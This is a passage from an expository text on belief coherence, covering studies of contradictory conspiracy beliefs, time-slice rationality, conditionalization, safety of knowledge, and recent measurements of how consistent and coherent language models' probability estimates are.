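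## Do people believe conspiracy theories that contradict each other?

Kate, who believes both that Diana was murdered and that Diana faked her own death, is invented. But for about ten years, many psychologists thought that conspiracy theorists often held contradictory beliefs like hers. The claim also reached newspapers, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called it remarkable. The evidence came from two small surveys of British students, and researchers have since argued about what those surveys measured.

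### Two surveys of students

*Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) reports how far 137 psychology students agreed with a range of conspiracy theories, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Three of the items gave rival accounts of Princess Diana's death: that a rogue cell of the British secret service killed her, that business enemies of the Fayed family killed her, and that she faked her death. Agreement with each account correlated positively with agreement with the other two, even though someone who accepts one should reject the others.

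| Pair of theories | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rogue cell and business enemies | 0.61 |
| Business enemies and faked death | 0.25 |
| Rogue cell and faked death | 0.15 (possibly chance) |

These positive correlations don't seem to come from some people's habit of agreeing with every survey statement, because students who blamed the rogue cell had a strong tendency to reject the statement that Diana's death was an accident.

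The second survey took place within six weeks of the May 2011 announcement that American forces had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. It asked 102 students about two theories: that he was already dead when the raid took place, and that he was still alive. The correlation between belief in the two theories was 0.21.

Wood and colleagues thought that the two theories were linked only through a broader belief that the authorities deceive the public. A person who holds that belief will find almost any unofficial account more credible. To test this, they also asked students whether the Obama administration was hiding something about the raid. Once they accounted for the answers, a student's view of one theory no longer helped to predict their view of the other. They concluded that believing bin Laden is alive apparently doesn't stop a person from also believing that he has been dead for years.

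### Suspecting both and believing both

Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, objects that the surveys didn't find anyone who believed two incompatible theories. A correlation depends on how people's answers compare with one another, so it can be positive even if nobody agrees with either theory. The average rating for the faked-death theory was 1.52 out of 7, so a student who answered 2 disagreed with it but still rated it above average. Hagen also points out that the highest correlation was between theories that needn't conflict, since secret agents and business rivals could have worked together.

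In the bin Laden survey, a student's score for a theory was the average of several ratings, including how plausible the theory was and whether it was worth considering. Wood and colleagues left out a rating of how interesting it was, because people can find two rival theories equally interesting without contradicting themselves. Hagen replies that people can also find two rival theories equally plausible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Lee Basham, in which someone who has lost her keys thinks it quite likely that they are in the front door and just as likely that they are in the kitchen, without believing they are in both places.

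Suppose a trusting person has credence 0.01 in each bin Laden theory and a suspicious person has credence 0.3 in each. The person with higher credence in one theory also has higher credence in the other, but both people are coherent. The suspicious person still has 0.4 left for the official story. Hagen's defence has a limit, though, because nobody could coherently have credence 0.8 in both theories.

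*Bayesian Belief Protection* also questions whether internal incoherence makes conspiracy beliefs irrational. It argues that a core conspiracy belief can be rational by Bayesian standards when it is part of a network of auxiliary beliefs. For example, the core belief might be that officials lied about the raid, and the auxiliary beliefs might be several tentative guesses about what they were hiding.

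In *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019) asked people what they had meant by their answers. They surveyed 252 school and university students in Serbia on a four-point scale with no middle option, and separated pairs of theories that might both be true from pairs that could not.

| Topic | Theories | Agreed with incompatible theories |
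|---|---|---|
| Origin of HIV | Made deliberately in the USA, in Europe or in Central Africa | 42% |
| Josip Broz Tito, the Yugoslav leader | American spy; Russian spy | 2% |
| Željko Ražnatović "Arkan", a paramilitary commander | Killed by the secret service; faked his death | 9% |
| Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president | Murdered in The Hague; faked his death | 2% |

Nearly half the students (48.4%) agreed with at least one such combination, mostly about the origin of HIV. They agreed with both theories much less often when a man was dead in one and alive in the other. The correlation between belief in the two theories was −0.27 for Arkan and close to zero for Milošević.

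Lukić and colleagues then interviewed 26 of the students who had given conflicting answers. Some said the detail on which the theories differed didn't matter to them. They were sure somebody had made HIV on purpose but had no firm view about where. Others treated the theories as possibilities, and one said of a supposed murder victim that "either he was killed, or he staged his own death". All the explanations of the dead-or-alive answers were of this second kind. A person who believes "one or the other" hasn't contradicted herself, although a survey with only "agree" and "disagree" as options may record her as agreeing with both.

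The students gave these explanations after the interviewer had pointed out the conflict and asked how both claims could be true, so some may have worked out a reconciliation on the spot. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people defend conflicting answers than of what they were thinking when they first answered.

### Who produces the correlation

van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, suspected that the positive correlations came mainly from people who reject every conspiracy theory. Someone who thinks Diana died in an accident will strongly disagree that she was murdered and strongly disagree that she faked her death. If a survey includes many people like this, their pairs of low answers can produce a positive correlation.

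Suppose 100 people rate their agreement with two rival theories from 1 to 5. Eighty accept the official story and answer 1 to both. The other 20 reject it. Ten of them favour the first theory and answer 5 and 2, and ten favour the second and answer 2 and 5. Everyone who favours one theory rejects the other, yet the correlation between the two ratings across the whole group is about 0.38.

In four studies, van Prooijen and colleagues asked 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States about 28 sets of rival theories. They also asked whether people accepted the official account of each event, so they could calculate separate correlations.

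| Group | Average correlation between rival theories |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| People who accepted the official story | 0.43 |
| People who rejected it | −0.13 |
| People who rejected it, dead-or-alive theories only | −0.25 |

The figure for all participants confirms Wood and colleagues' finding, but the rest of the table is evidence against their interpretation. Among people who rejected the official story, those who thought someone had died in secret were less likely than others to think he was alive. There were exceptions, such as Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change. Among them, belief that the climate is changing but humans aren't the cause had a correlation of 0.33 with belief that it isn't changing at all.

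Some of the groups were small. In one study, 39 people rejected the official account of bin Laden's death and 29 rejected the official account of Elvis Presley's. Van Prooijen and colleagues reply that small groups are themselves a reason to doubt that contradictory belief is common. On average, fewer than 3% of their participants agreed with both theories in a pair, and van Prooijen calls such people "the exceptions, not the rule" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally*.

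The count is better evidence for that claim than the negative correlations are, because a correlation, positive or negative, doesn't measure how many people hold conflicting beliefs. Suppose half of those who reject an official story rate their agreement with two rival theories as 5 and 4, and the other half rate it as 4 and 5. The correlation among them is −1, yet they all agree with both theories.

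### Probabilities that add up to more than 1

Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, make this criticism of both sides and propose a score for each person instead. They treat ratings as credences. Rival theories about one event are usually contraries, so credences in them are coherent if they add up to no more than 1. The score, *I*, is zero for anyone who meets this condition. For anyone else, it is the distance from their pair of credences to the nearest coherent pair:

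*I* = (*A* + *B* − 1) / √2

Credences of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1.4, so *I* is 0.4 / √2, or about 0.28. The highest possible score is about 0.71, for someone certain of both theories. Carl had the same credences in the accuracy dominance argument, and squaring his *I* gives 0.08, the amount by which he could improve his Brier score no matter what was true.

Miani and colleagues applied the score to 8,590 people from eight earlier studies. Nearly nine in ten of them came from the studies by van Prooijen and colleagues, so the two teams were largely describing the same answers. Miani's team also measured "conspiracism", a person's general readiness to believe in conspiracies. For some studies they used a questionnaire with items such as whether secret organisations influence political decisions. For the van Prooijen data, they used the share of official stories that the person rejected.

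Of the people high in conspiracism, 58% were incoherent on at least one pair of theories, compared with 11% of the rest. A model fitted to the data predicts that a person at the very top of the conspiracism scale has a 91% chance of being incoherent, and a person at the very bottom a 3% chance. The 91% figure therefore doesn't describe conspiracy theorists in general.

### How 3% and 58% can both be right

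These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 3% is an average for single pairs of theories among all participants, most of whom accept the official stories. The 58% is for people high in conspiracism, who had several chances to be incoherent. Someone with a 10% chance of exceeding the limit on each of eight unrelated pairs would have a 57% chance of exceeding it at least once. When Miani and colleagues analyzed the van Prooijen data one topic at a time, they found that on average 28% of those who rejected the official story were incoherent, compared with 9% of those who accepted it.

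The rest of the gap comes from how the studies define a conflict. van Prooijen and colleagues counted people who agreed with both theories, whereas Miani and colleagues counted people whose credences added up to more than 1. They converted ratings to credences by setting the lowest answer to 0 and the highest to 1, and spacing the others evenly between them. On a five-point scale, "disagree" becomes 0.25, "unsure" becomes 0.5 and "agree" becomes 0.75.

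| Answers to two rival theories | Credences | Agrees with both? | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, unsure | 0.5 and 0.5 | No | 0 |
| Agree, disagree | 0.75 and 0.25 | No | 0 |
| Agree, unsure | 0.75 and 0.5 | No | 0.18 |
| Strongly agree, disagree | 1 and 0.25 | No | 0.18 |
| Agree, agree | 0.75 and 0.75 | Yes | 0.35 |
| Strongly agree, strongly agree | 1 and 1 | Yes | 0.71 |

Someone who agrees that Diana was murdered and is unsure whether she faked her death is therefore incoherent by this measure. That may be fair if she really gives the second theory an even chance, but "unsure" can also mean "I haven't thought about it". The result in the fourth row is harder to accept. A person who strongly agrees with one theory and disagrees with its rival seems logically consistent, and she counts as incoherent only because the conversion turns "strongly agree" into certainty. If she meant probabilities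 of 0.9 and 0.1, she is coherent.

Miani and colleagues defend the conversion by citing research in which ratings and explicit probabilities gave very similar results. They also checked whether careless answers could explain their findings. For each pair of theories, they simulated people whose two answers were unrelated but as high or low overall as the real ones. Real participants were more incoherent than simulated ones, including among those high in conspiracism.

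Another worry was that rejecting official stories isn't an independent measure of conspiracism, because someone who rejects the official account of Diana's death has more credence to divide among the alternatives. Dropping the van Prooijen studies hardly changed the results, although it left only 949 people, all from Serbia.

The score may also be unfair to believers. Suppose two people are equally careless, and each gives credences up to 0.2 too high or too low. One of them should have credence 0.1 in each of two theories, and the other should have 0.5 in one and 0.4 in the other. The first person's total can't rise above 0.6, but the second person's can reach 1.3. Only the second can count as incoherent, because the score for contraries penalises only totals above 1.

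### Invented events

Miani and colleagues designed an experiment to deal with several of these problems. They recruited 469 people in the United States and described 16 invented events in Europe, so that nobody could have heard the theories before. In one, a politician's eight-year-old daughter, Chloe, disappears while skiing and comes home three days later. Participants saw two claims about each event side by side and gave each a probability from 0 to 100, so the researchers didn't have to convert ratings into probabilities.

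Some pairs were rival conspiracies, such as the claims that Chloe's father had secretly held her to misuse public funds and that she had escaped from forced child labour. Others were rival accidents, such as a fall from a cliff and an avalanche. The remaining pairs were a claim and its denial, whose probabilities must add up to exactly 100. A sceptic who gives 30 to both is as incoherent as a believer who gives 70 to both, so the test no longer favours people who give low answers.

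| Pair of claims | Were people higher in conspiracism incoherent more often? | When incoherent, were they further from coherence? |
|---|---|---|
| Two rival conspiracies | Yes | Yes |
| A conspiracy and its denial | Yes | No |
| Two rival accidents | No clear link | No clear link |
| An accident and its denial | Yes | No |

The results were almost the same when totals for a claim and its denial could fall anywhere from 95 to 105, so small arithmetic errors don't explain them.

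Miani and colleagues infer two causes. People high in conspiracism seem to pay less attention to whether their answers fit together, which would explain why they also make mistakes about an accident and its denial. Their general outlook also makes two rival conspiracies both seem likely, which pushes the total further above 100. Wood and colleagues proposed something close to this second cause in 2012. It can't affect answers about a conspiracy and its denial, because an outlook that favours one counts against the other.

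If inattention fully explained the first part, we might expect it to affect judgments about rival accidents too. Perhaps it does, but people who give both accidents a low probability can be careless without the total exceeding 100%.

The Chloe example also shows how hard it is to write claims that truly exclude each other. An avalanche could sweep a child off a cliff, so someone who gave 60 to the avalanche and 60 to the fall might be coherent. Some of the conspiracies are also compatible, since a father who held his daughter in secret might also have forced her to work. Participants probably read the claims as rival explanations, but Miani and colleagues themselves insist that incompatibility depends on logic, not on how people read a pair. The results for a claim and its denial don't have this problem.

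Many participants were barely incoherent. The experiment never offered a conspiracy and an accident together as explanations of the same event, so it can't show how people divide their credence between an official story and its rivals. Miani and colleagues also introduced the invented events, the probability scale and the wording "It is true that" at once, so they don't know how much each affected the answers.

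### Comparing people who are equally wrong

The experiment gives good evidence that people high in conspiracism are more often incoherent. It can't show whether they are worse thinkers than equally accurate people who are coherent, because the events were invented and nobody's answers about them could be accurate or inaccurate.

With real events, incoherence and inaccuracy are hard to separate. Suppose two rival theories are both false. A person whose credences in them add up to more than 1 must have a Brier score above 0.5, since even credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Someone who rejects both theories can score close to zero. So if we simply compare incoherent people with everyone else, we are also comparing people who are badly wrong with people who are mostly right.

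A fairer comparison would match people like Carl with people like Finn, who was certain of one theory and rejected the other. Carl and Finn are equally inaccurate if both theories are false, but *I* is 0.28 for Carl and 0 for Finn. None of these studies matched people this way.

In *Both a bioweapon and a hoax*, Petrović and Žeželj (2022) found that people who endorsed incompatible theories about COVID-19 relied more on intuition and were less actively open-minded. They were also more prone to "doublethink", a general tendency to accept incompatible statements. But anyone who accepts two incompatible theories has at least one false belief, so these traits might go with believing false theories rather than with contradicting oneself. Comparing people whose beliefs are equally accurate could help separate these explanations. Even if the traits went with contradiction in that comparison, philosophers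 would still disagree about whether contradiction is a fault in itself.

Some evidence suggests that seeing a contradiction doesn't make people give it up. Miani and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Petrović and Žeželj trained people to detect inconsistencies, asked them to reconcile incompatible claims, or confronted them with their own conflicting answers. None of this made people less likely to endorse incompatible statements, largely because they found ways to explain the conflict away. So someone like Kate may be harder to correct than her obvious mistake suggests. But the experiment didn't compare people like her with people whose beliefs were equally false but consistent.

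## Inconsistent answers over time and robustness

The surveys of conspiracy beliefs compared answers that people gave in one sitting. People also answer the same question differently on different days. That isn't a fault if they have learned something in between, but switching without learning anything is harder to defend, even if the person's beliefs are coherent on each day.

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden describes a physicist called Fickle Frank. Frank favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast and another by mid-morning, switches again at lunchtime, and has settled on yet another by tea. He hasn't gained any new evidence that would explain these changes. Most people would call Frank irrational, but philosophers disagree about whether his fault lies in the switching or in what he believes at each moment.

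### Rationality at a single moment

Hedden denies that people must agree with their earlier selves in a way that they needn't agree with their colleagues. The difference seems plausible because we criticise Frank for switching between interpretations, but we don't criticise a conference of physicists who defend a dozen between them. Hedden thinks the physicists may reasonably disagree because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, they would all have to believe the same thing, and so would Frank at different times. On this view, Frank goes wrong whenever he believes something that his evidence doesn't support, and the switching isn't a further fault.

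Hedden claims that what a person should believe now doesn't depend directly on what she believes at other times, though it can depend on what she now remembers. Hedden also claims that her beliefs about her own past or future opinions should count for no more than her beliefs about other people's opinions. Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, also defends the view that rationality concerns one moment at a time.

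In one of Hedden's arguments, a woman steps into a teleporter in New York. The machine destroys her body, and exact copies of her appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But if the copy in Los Angeles then sees something new, we can work out what she should believe from her evidence without deciding who she is. Under a rule that tied her beliefs to those of her earlier self, we would first have to decide whether she is the same person as the original.

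His other argument is that being rational means believing what makes sense from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. If Frank has completely forgotten an opinion he held at breakfast, it is not part of his perspective at lunch.

A critic could replace "the same person" with "someone whose memories and character are continuous with hers". Hedden replies that such continuity comes in degrees, and that it is hard to see how a precise rule could take those degrees into account. He also asks why continuity with an earlier person should matter to what one believes about physics, since it isn't evidence about physics.

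Hedden's explanation of Frank's mistake assumes that the same evidence never permits two different opinions. If Frank's evidence permits both his breakfast view and his lunchtime view, then he believed nothing unreasonable at either time, and his only possible mistake is breaking a rule that links his opinions at different times. Someone who rejects such rules could say that switching between two reasonable opinions is harmless in itself, though it would make it hard for Frank to finish a research project.

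### Planning how to learn

The best-known rule linking beliefs over time is conditionalization. It requires that when a person learns *E* and nothing more, her new credence in any claim *H* should equal her old credence in *H* given *E*:

P₁(*H*) = P₀(*H* | *E*)

Suppose Tess is about to hear the result of a blood test on Diana's driver, and has these credences.

| | Accident | Not an accident |
|---|---|---|
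| Test positive | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Test negative | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Her credence in an accident is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Under conditionalization, it should become 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 if the test is positive and 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40 if it is negative.

One argument for this rule appeals to accuracy. Before the result comes in, Tess can compare plans by the squared error she expects from each, scoring only her credence that it was an accident.

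| Plan | Credence after a positive test | Credence after a negative test | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Ignore the test | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Become certain | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalizing has the best expected accuracy of any plan for updating on new evidence, if the accuracy measure is strictly proper.

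The argument also counts against changing one's mind for no reason. Suppose Tess will hear nothing new, but expects a mood swing to move her from 0.70 to either 0.90 or 0.50 tomorrow. Each is equally likely, however Diana died. Her expected squared error is then 0.25, compared with 0.21 if she stays at 0.70. The difference is the square of the swing, 0.2² = 0.04.

But this shows only which plan Tess should prefer today. Suppose she wakes up tomorrow with credence 0.90. Judged from that credence, her expected squared error is 0.09 if she stays at 0.90 and 0.13 if she goes back to 0.70. So by the same reasoning, she should now stay at 0.90. To criticise her, we need a further principle that people should stick to their plans unless they learn something, and Hedden would reject that. He replaces conditionalization with a rule about which credences fit a person's present evidence. People who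 follow his rule at every moment will have fairly stable opinions anyway, because their evidence usually changes slowly.

### Answers that could easily have been wrong

Even if Frank's switching is not a separate fault, it may prevent him from knowing things. Ernest Sosa and other epistemologists hold that a belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. A woman who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true belief, but she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes later. So her belief isn't safe, and she doesn't know the time.

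This definition needs an adjustment for claims that couldn't have been false. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether seven is prime and it lands on "yes", his belief couldn't have been false, but he still doesn't know that seven is prime. Defenders of safety therefore ask whether the person's way of forming the belief could easily have produced a false one.

A man who says Diana's death was an "accident" or "murder" depending on his mood fails this test. If it was an accident, his belief is true when he says so, but he could easily have been in the other mood. Giving the same answer every time isn't enough for safety, since a person can be wrong every time.

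Two people who are equally accurate today can therefore differ in how much they know. But safety is also about accuracy, since it concerns how accurate a person would be in other situations that could easily have arisen. The comparisons of Anna with Ben and Kate with Leo held accuracy fixed at only one time.

### Three people who are right 70% of the time

Suppose Rita, Theo and Uma each answer a long list of yes/no questions, and each is right 70% of the time.

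- Rita is always right about the same 70% of the questions and always wrong about the rest.
- Theo has a 0.7 chance of being right each time anyone asks him any question, whatever he said before.
- Uma is right 95% of the time when the wording is neutral and 45% of the time when it is leading, as in "Surely the driver was sober?" She hears each kind of wording equally often.

Suppose also that, however the questions are worded, Uma is right about 45% of them and wrong about 5%, and that she is right about the other half only when the wording is neutral. Suppose that wording makes no difference to Rita or Theo.

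| | Rita | Theo | Uma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a single asking | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Gives the same answer on two askings | 100% | 58% | 75% |
| Majority of five answers is right | 70% | 84% | 70% |
| Right all five times | 70% | 17% | 47% |
| Right when all the wording is leading | 70% | 70% | 45% |

Theo agrees with himself when he is right twice or wrong twice, so his figure in the second row is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. He is the least consistent of the three, but the only one who gains from being asked the same question repeatedly. Because his errors are independent, a majority of five answers is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. Rita repeats her errors, so asking her again does not help.

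This doesn't make Theo better for every purpose. Suppose five patients separately ask a pharmacist whether they can take the same two drugs together. A pharmacist like Rita gives all five the right answer on 70% of such questions and all five the wrong answer on the rest. A pharmacist like Theo gives all five the right answer only 17% of the time, but almost never gives all five the wrong one. Both mislead the same number of patients on average.

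Rita does better than Theo on safety. If the methods behind her right answers wouldn't easily have given her wrong ones on those questions, she may know the answers to 70% of all the questions. Theo had a 30% chance of being wrong each time he answered, so on most accounts of safety he knows none of the answers. Yet someone who asks him the same question 25 times can be more confident of his majority answer than of anything Rita says.

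We can also use disagreement to estimate a minimum error rate before we know the right answers. When two answers to a yes/no question differ, exactly one is wrong. Theo's answers differ 42% of the time, so at least 21% of them are wrong. Rita's perfect agreement gives no such minimum, since she would be just as consistent if she were wrong about everything.

Sorting Uma's answers by wording shows that their inconsistency comes from the wording, not from chance. She never changes her answer when the wording stays the same, but she changes it on half the questions when the wording changes. Anyone who discovers this can use neutral wording and get correct answers to 95% of the questions. Averaging over both kinds of wording would leave her accuracy at 70%.

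Her accuracy therefore isn't robust, because it depends on the wording. If all the questions were leading, it would fall to 45%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Rita's accuracy is robust to wording but not to the choice of questions. If an examiner asked only about her weak subjects, she would get everything wrong, while Theo would still get 70% right.

Real people rarely make errors as independent as Theo's. Suppose Wes has a 0.9 chance of being right on two-thirds of the questions and a 0.3 chance on the others. He is also right 70% of the time, but taking the majority of his five answers to each question raises this only to about 72%, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard questions.

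So inconsistency can make errors easier to average out, and it can reveal that a person's accuracy depends on how a question is worded. Neither point shows that giving the same answer every time is a virtue in itself. Whether Rita or Theo is more useful depends on what we want to do with their answers.

### Bias and variance

For numerical estimates, there is an exact way to separate the errors that averaging removes from those it leaves. Suppose a person estimates the same quantity many times. Her average squared error is the sum of two parts:

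average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a person's average estimate and the truth. Variance is the average squared gap between her individual estimates and their average. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance by *n* but leaves the bias unchanged.

Suppose the right answer is 30 and a person's guesses average 40, with a variance of 144. Her average squared error is 10² + 144 = 244. If she averages two independent guesses, this falls to 100 + 72 = 172. Averaging more guesses brings it closer to 100 but never below. Someone who always gives the same answer, with the same squared error of 244, is about 15.6 away from the truth and can't improve by averaging. So if two people have the same average squared error, the one whose estimates vary more must have the smaller bias.

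In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether people can benefit from averaging their own guesses. They asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either straight away or three weeks later. The second guesses were less accurate than the first on average, but the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

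Vul and Pashler estimated that a second guess made straight away helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later about a third as much. People who have had time to forget their first guess probably rely on it less. A second guess that relies heavily on the first adds little, just as Jack's report added little if he had copied Iris. In the numerical example above, if the woman's two guesses had a correlation of 0.8, averaging them would reduce her squared error only from 244 to about 230.

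Because Vul and Pashler asked people for a second, different guess, their results don't show how much people's answers vary when nobody asks them to change. But the results suggest that a person's first guess doesn't use everything she knows. This fits the model by Zhu and colleagues, since a second attempt could bring new imagined examples to mind.

### Asking language models again

People asked the same question twice may remember their first answer. Researchers can avoid this with a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, by asking each question in a separate session with no record of the others. Four recent studies of language models and one of other prediction models bear on whether inconsistent answers are also inaccurate. All five are preprints, papers released without waiting for peer review.

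Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven models gave the same probability by two routes. In one problem, a newspaper reports that a textile plant won't close, and the prompt describes how often careful and careless newspapers are right. The model has to estimate the probability that the plant will close. In other sessions it estimates how likely the newspaper is to be careful, and how likely the plant is to close if the newspaper is careful or careless. With the correct answers, the two routes agree:

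0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model's direct answer may differ from the answer its other estimates imply for two reasons. Its answers may vary with the wording, so that the gap is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, or its estimates may conflict however the questions are worded. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that", to distinguish between these explanations. Averaging over wordings reduces the first kind of gap but not the second.

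The table gives the results in log-odds, where a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The columns use different kinds of average, so models can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Average gap between routes | Variation with wording | Gap that persists across wordings | Error of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
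| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but much more of Gemini's persists when the wording changes, and Gemini's direct answers are much less accurate than GLM's. A large persistent gap doesn't always go with inaccurate answers, though. DeepSeek's is about as large as Gemini's, and its answers are nearly as accurate as those of the best model. DeepSeek was almost perfectly coherent on most problems and consistently incoherent on a few. The estimates of persistent incoherence are imprecise because they come from only 57 problems.

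Within each model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors (correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). Potash notes that this is partly true by construction, because when the two routes give very different probabilities, at least one must be far from the truth. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Potash measured coherence and accuracy on the same problems.

The gaps can still be useful as a warning, because anyone can calculate them without knowing the right answers. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as great when the gap was large as when it was small. But a gap doesn't show which route to trust. When the two routes clearly disagreed, the indirect one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku.

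Potash also found no sign that longer reasoning makes a model more coherent. The two most coherent models generated the least text before answering. Across different wordings of the same question, answers that followed more reasoning were no more coherent. Longer reasoning may therefore differ from the kind of extra thought Zhu and colleagues meant.

### Coffee, phone batteries and stock prices

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by how much money a bookmaker could be sure of winning from a model's forecasts. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, one question at a time, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. In one set of answers, the probabilities of two neighbouring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, but the probability of the two ranges combined was 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833.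 A bookmaker could win about 1.1p for every £1 staked, whatever the stock did, by betting on each narrow range and against the combined one.

The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, would have lost about 0.2p per £1 on average, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, about 20p. Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores for all 15 models between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Better models may simply do better at both coherence and accuracy. Some models may also have seen the actual stock prices in training, which would have affected their accuracy scores.

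Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant notes to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts more incoherent. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Irrelevant details like these could increase incoherence about tenfold.

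This resembles Uma's trouble with leading questions, but Andrews and Sarkar report how the notes affected the model's coherence, not its accuracy. They tested the notes on only one model. A hint of optimism might reasonably count as weak evidence about a stock, but it wouldn't justify conflicting forecasts.

GPT-OSS-120B also shows that responses can be consistent without being coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it exactly the same question five times, 95% of its answers were identical all five times. But its answers to different questions still conflicted, and averaging the repeated answers helped only a little. When all 14 questions about a stock were in one prompt, the model could avoid nearly all the incoherence, much as Kate could notice her contradiction if she thought about both theories at once.

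### One belief or several

When someone's answers vary, we can ask whether he has a steady opinion that he expresses unreliably or no steady opinion. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for a way to test this. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet.

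They then estimated a single number for each case, meant to represent the model's degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted answers they had set aside. It predicted them well for the most capable models but much worse for weaker ones. The strongest models also mostly treated equivalent choices the same way, while weaker models often didn't, for example requiring a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet.

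In a further experiment on two less capable models, Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning, and the rest remained when the reasoning was the same. So some inconsistent answers come from different ways of thinking through the same evidence, as when a person reconsiders a problem and reaches another conclusion.

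Two runs of the same model are like the two teleported copies in Hedden's puzzle. They can start from the same prompt and reach different conclusions after different reasoning. Smolin and Wilder suggest that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to each run and not just to the model as a whole. If we do that, two conflicting answers look more like a disagreement between two people than like one person's contradiction.

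Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, study whether a model's support for a claim survives when other claims come into view. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its support for the claim about Oslo would then be more fragile. They define the stability of a belief as a fraction:

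stability = (other claims that leave the belief above the threshold for belief) / (all other claims that the model doesn't reject)

Suppose there are 200 other claims that a model doesn't reject. If the probability of a belief stays above the threshold given 176 of them, the belief's stability is 0.88. Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the models' internal activity instead of asking the models for them. They then paired beliefs that had about the same probability but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge each belief three times.

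The test covered 12 models in three subject areas. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average when challenged. But the evidence for each combination was often weak. The difference was clearly in the expected direction in only 11 combinations, and clearly in the opposite direction in one.

A belief can be stable without being accurate. Dies and colleagues note that a false belief would be very stable if it survived all counterevidence, and Vera's theory about the secret society is an example. A stable belief is safe only if it is also true and came from a method that doesn't easily lead to error.

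### Expecting one's own opinion to change

A person can also be incoherent about her own future opinions. Before the blood test, Tess gives a 0.75 chance to a positive result and a 0.25 chance to a negative one. Her credence in an accident will be 0.80 if the result is positive and 0.40 if it is negative. Her expected future credence is therefore 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70, the same as her present credence. The two are always equal for someone who is sure that she will conditionalize. If Tess instead expected her credence to average 0.60 after the test, she would seem to have a reason to lower it before the test.

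Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, apply this test to many kinds of statistical prediction models. They simulate new data from a model's own predictions, update the model on the data, and compare its average new prediction with its old one. As with repeated guesses, they separate the systematic shift, which a coherent model wouldn't have, from the variation that comes from different data. They measure incoherence by dividing the squared size of the shift by the variation.

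A model that fails the test is open to a Dutch book over time, because a bookmaker can trade with it before and after the update. If the model's present probability is 0.70 and its expected future probability is 0.60, the bookmaker can guarantee a profit of up to 0.10 / 1.10, or about 9%, of its starting money under Reason and colleagues' rules.

But models that failed the test could still make accurate predictions. One version or another of TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, had the smallest prediction error on seven of eight datasets. On all five classification datasets, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a rival method that was generally less accurate.

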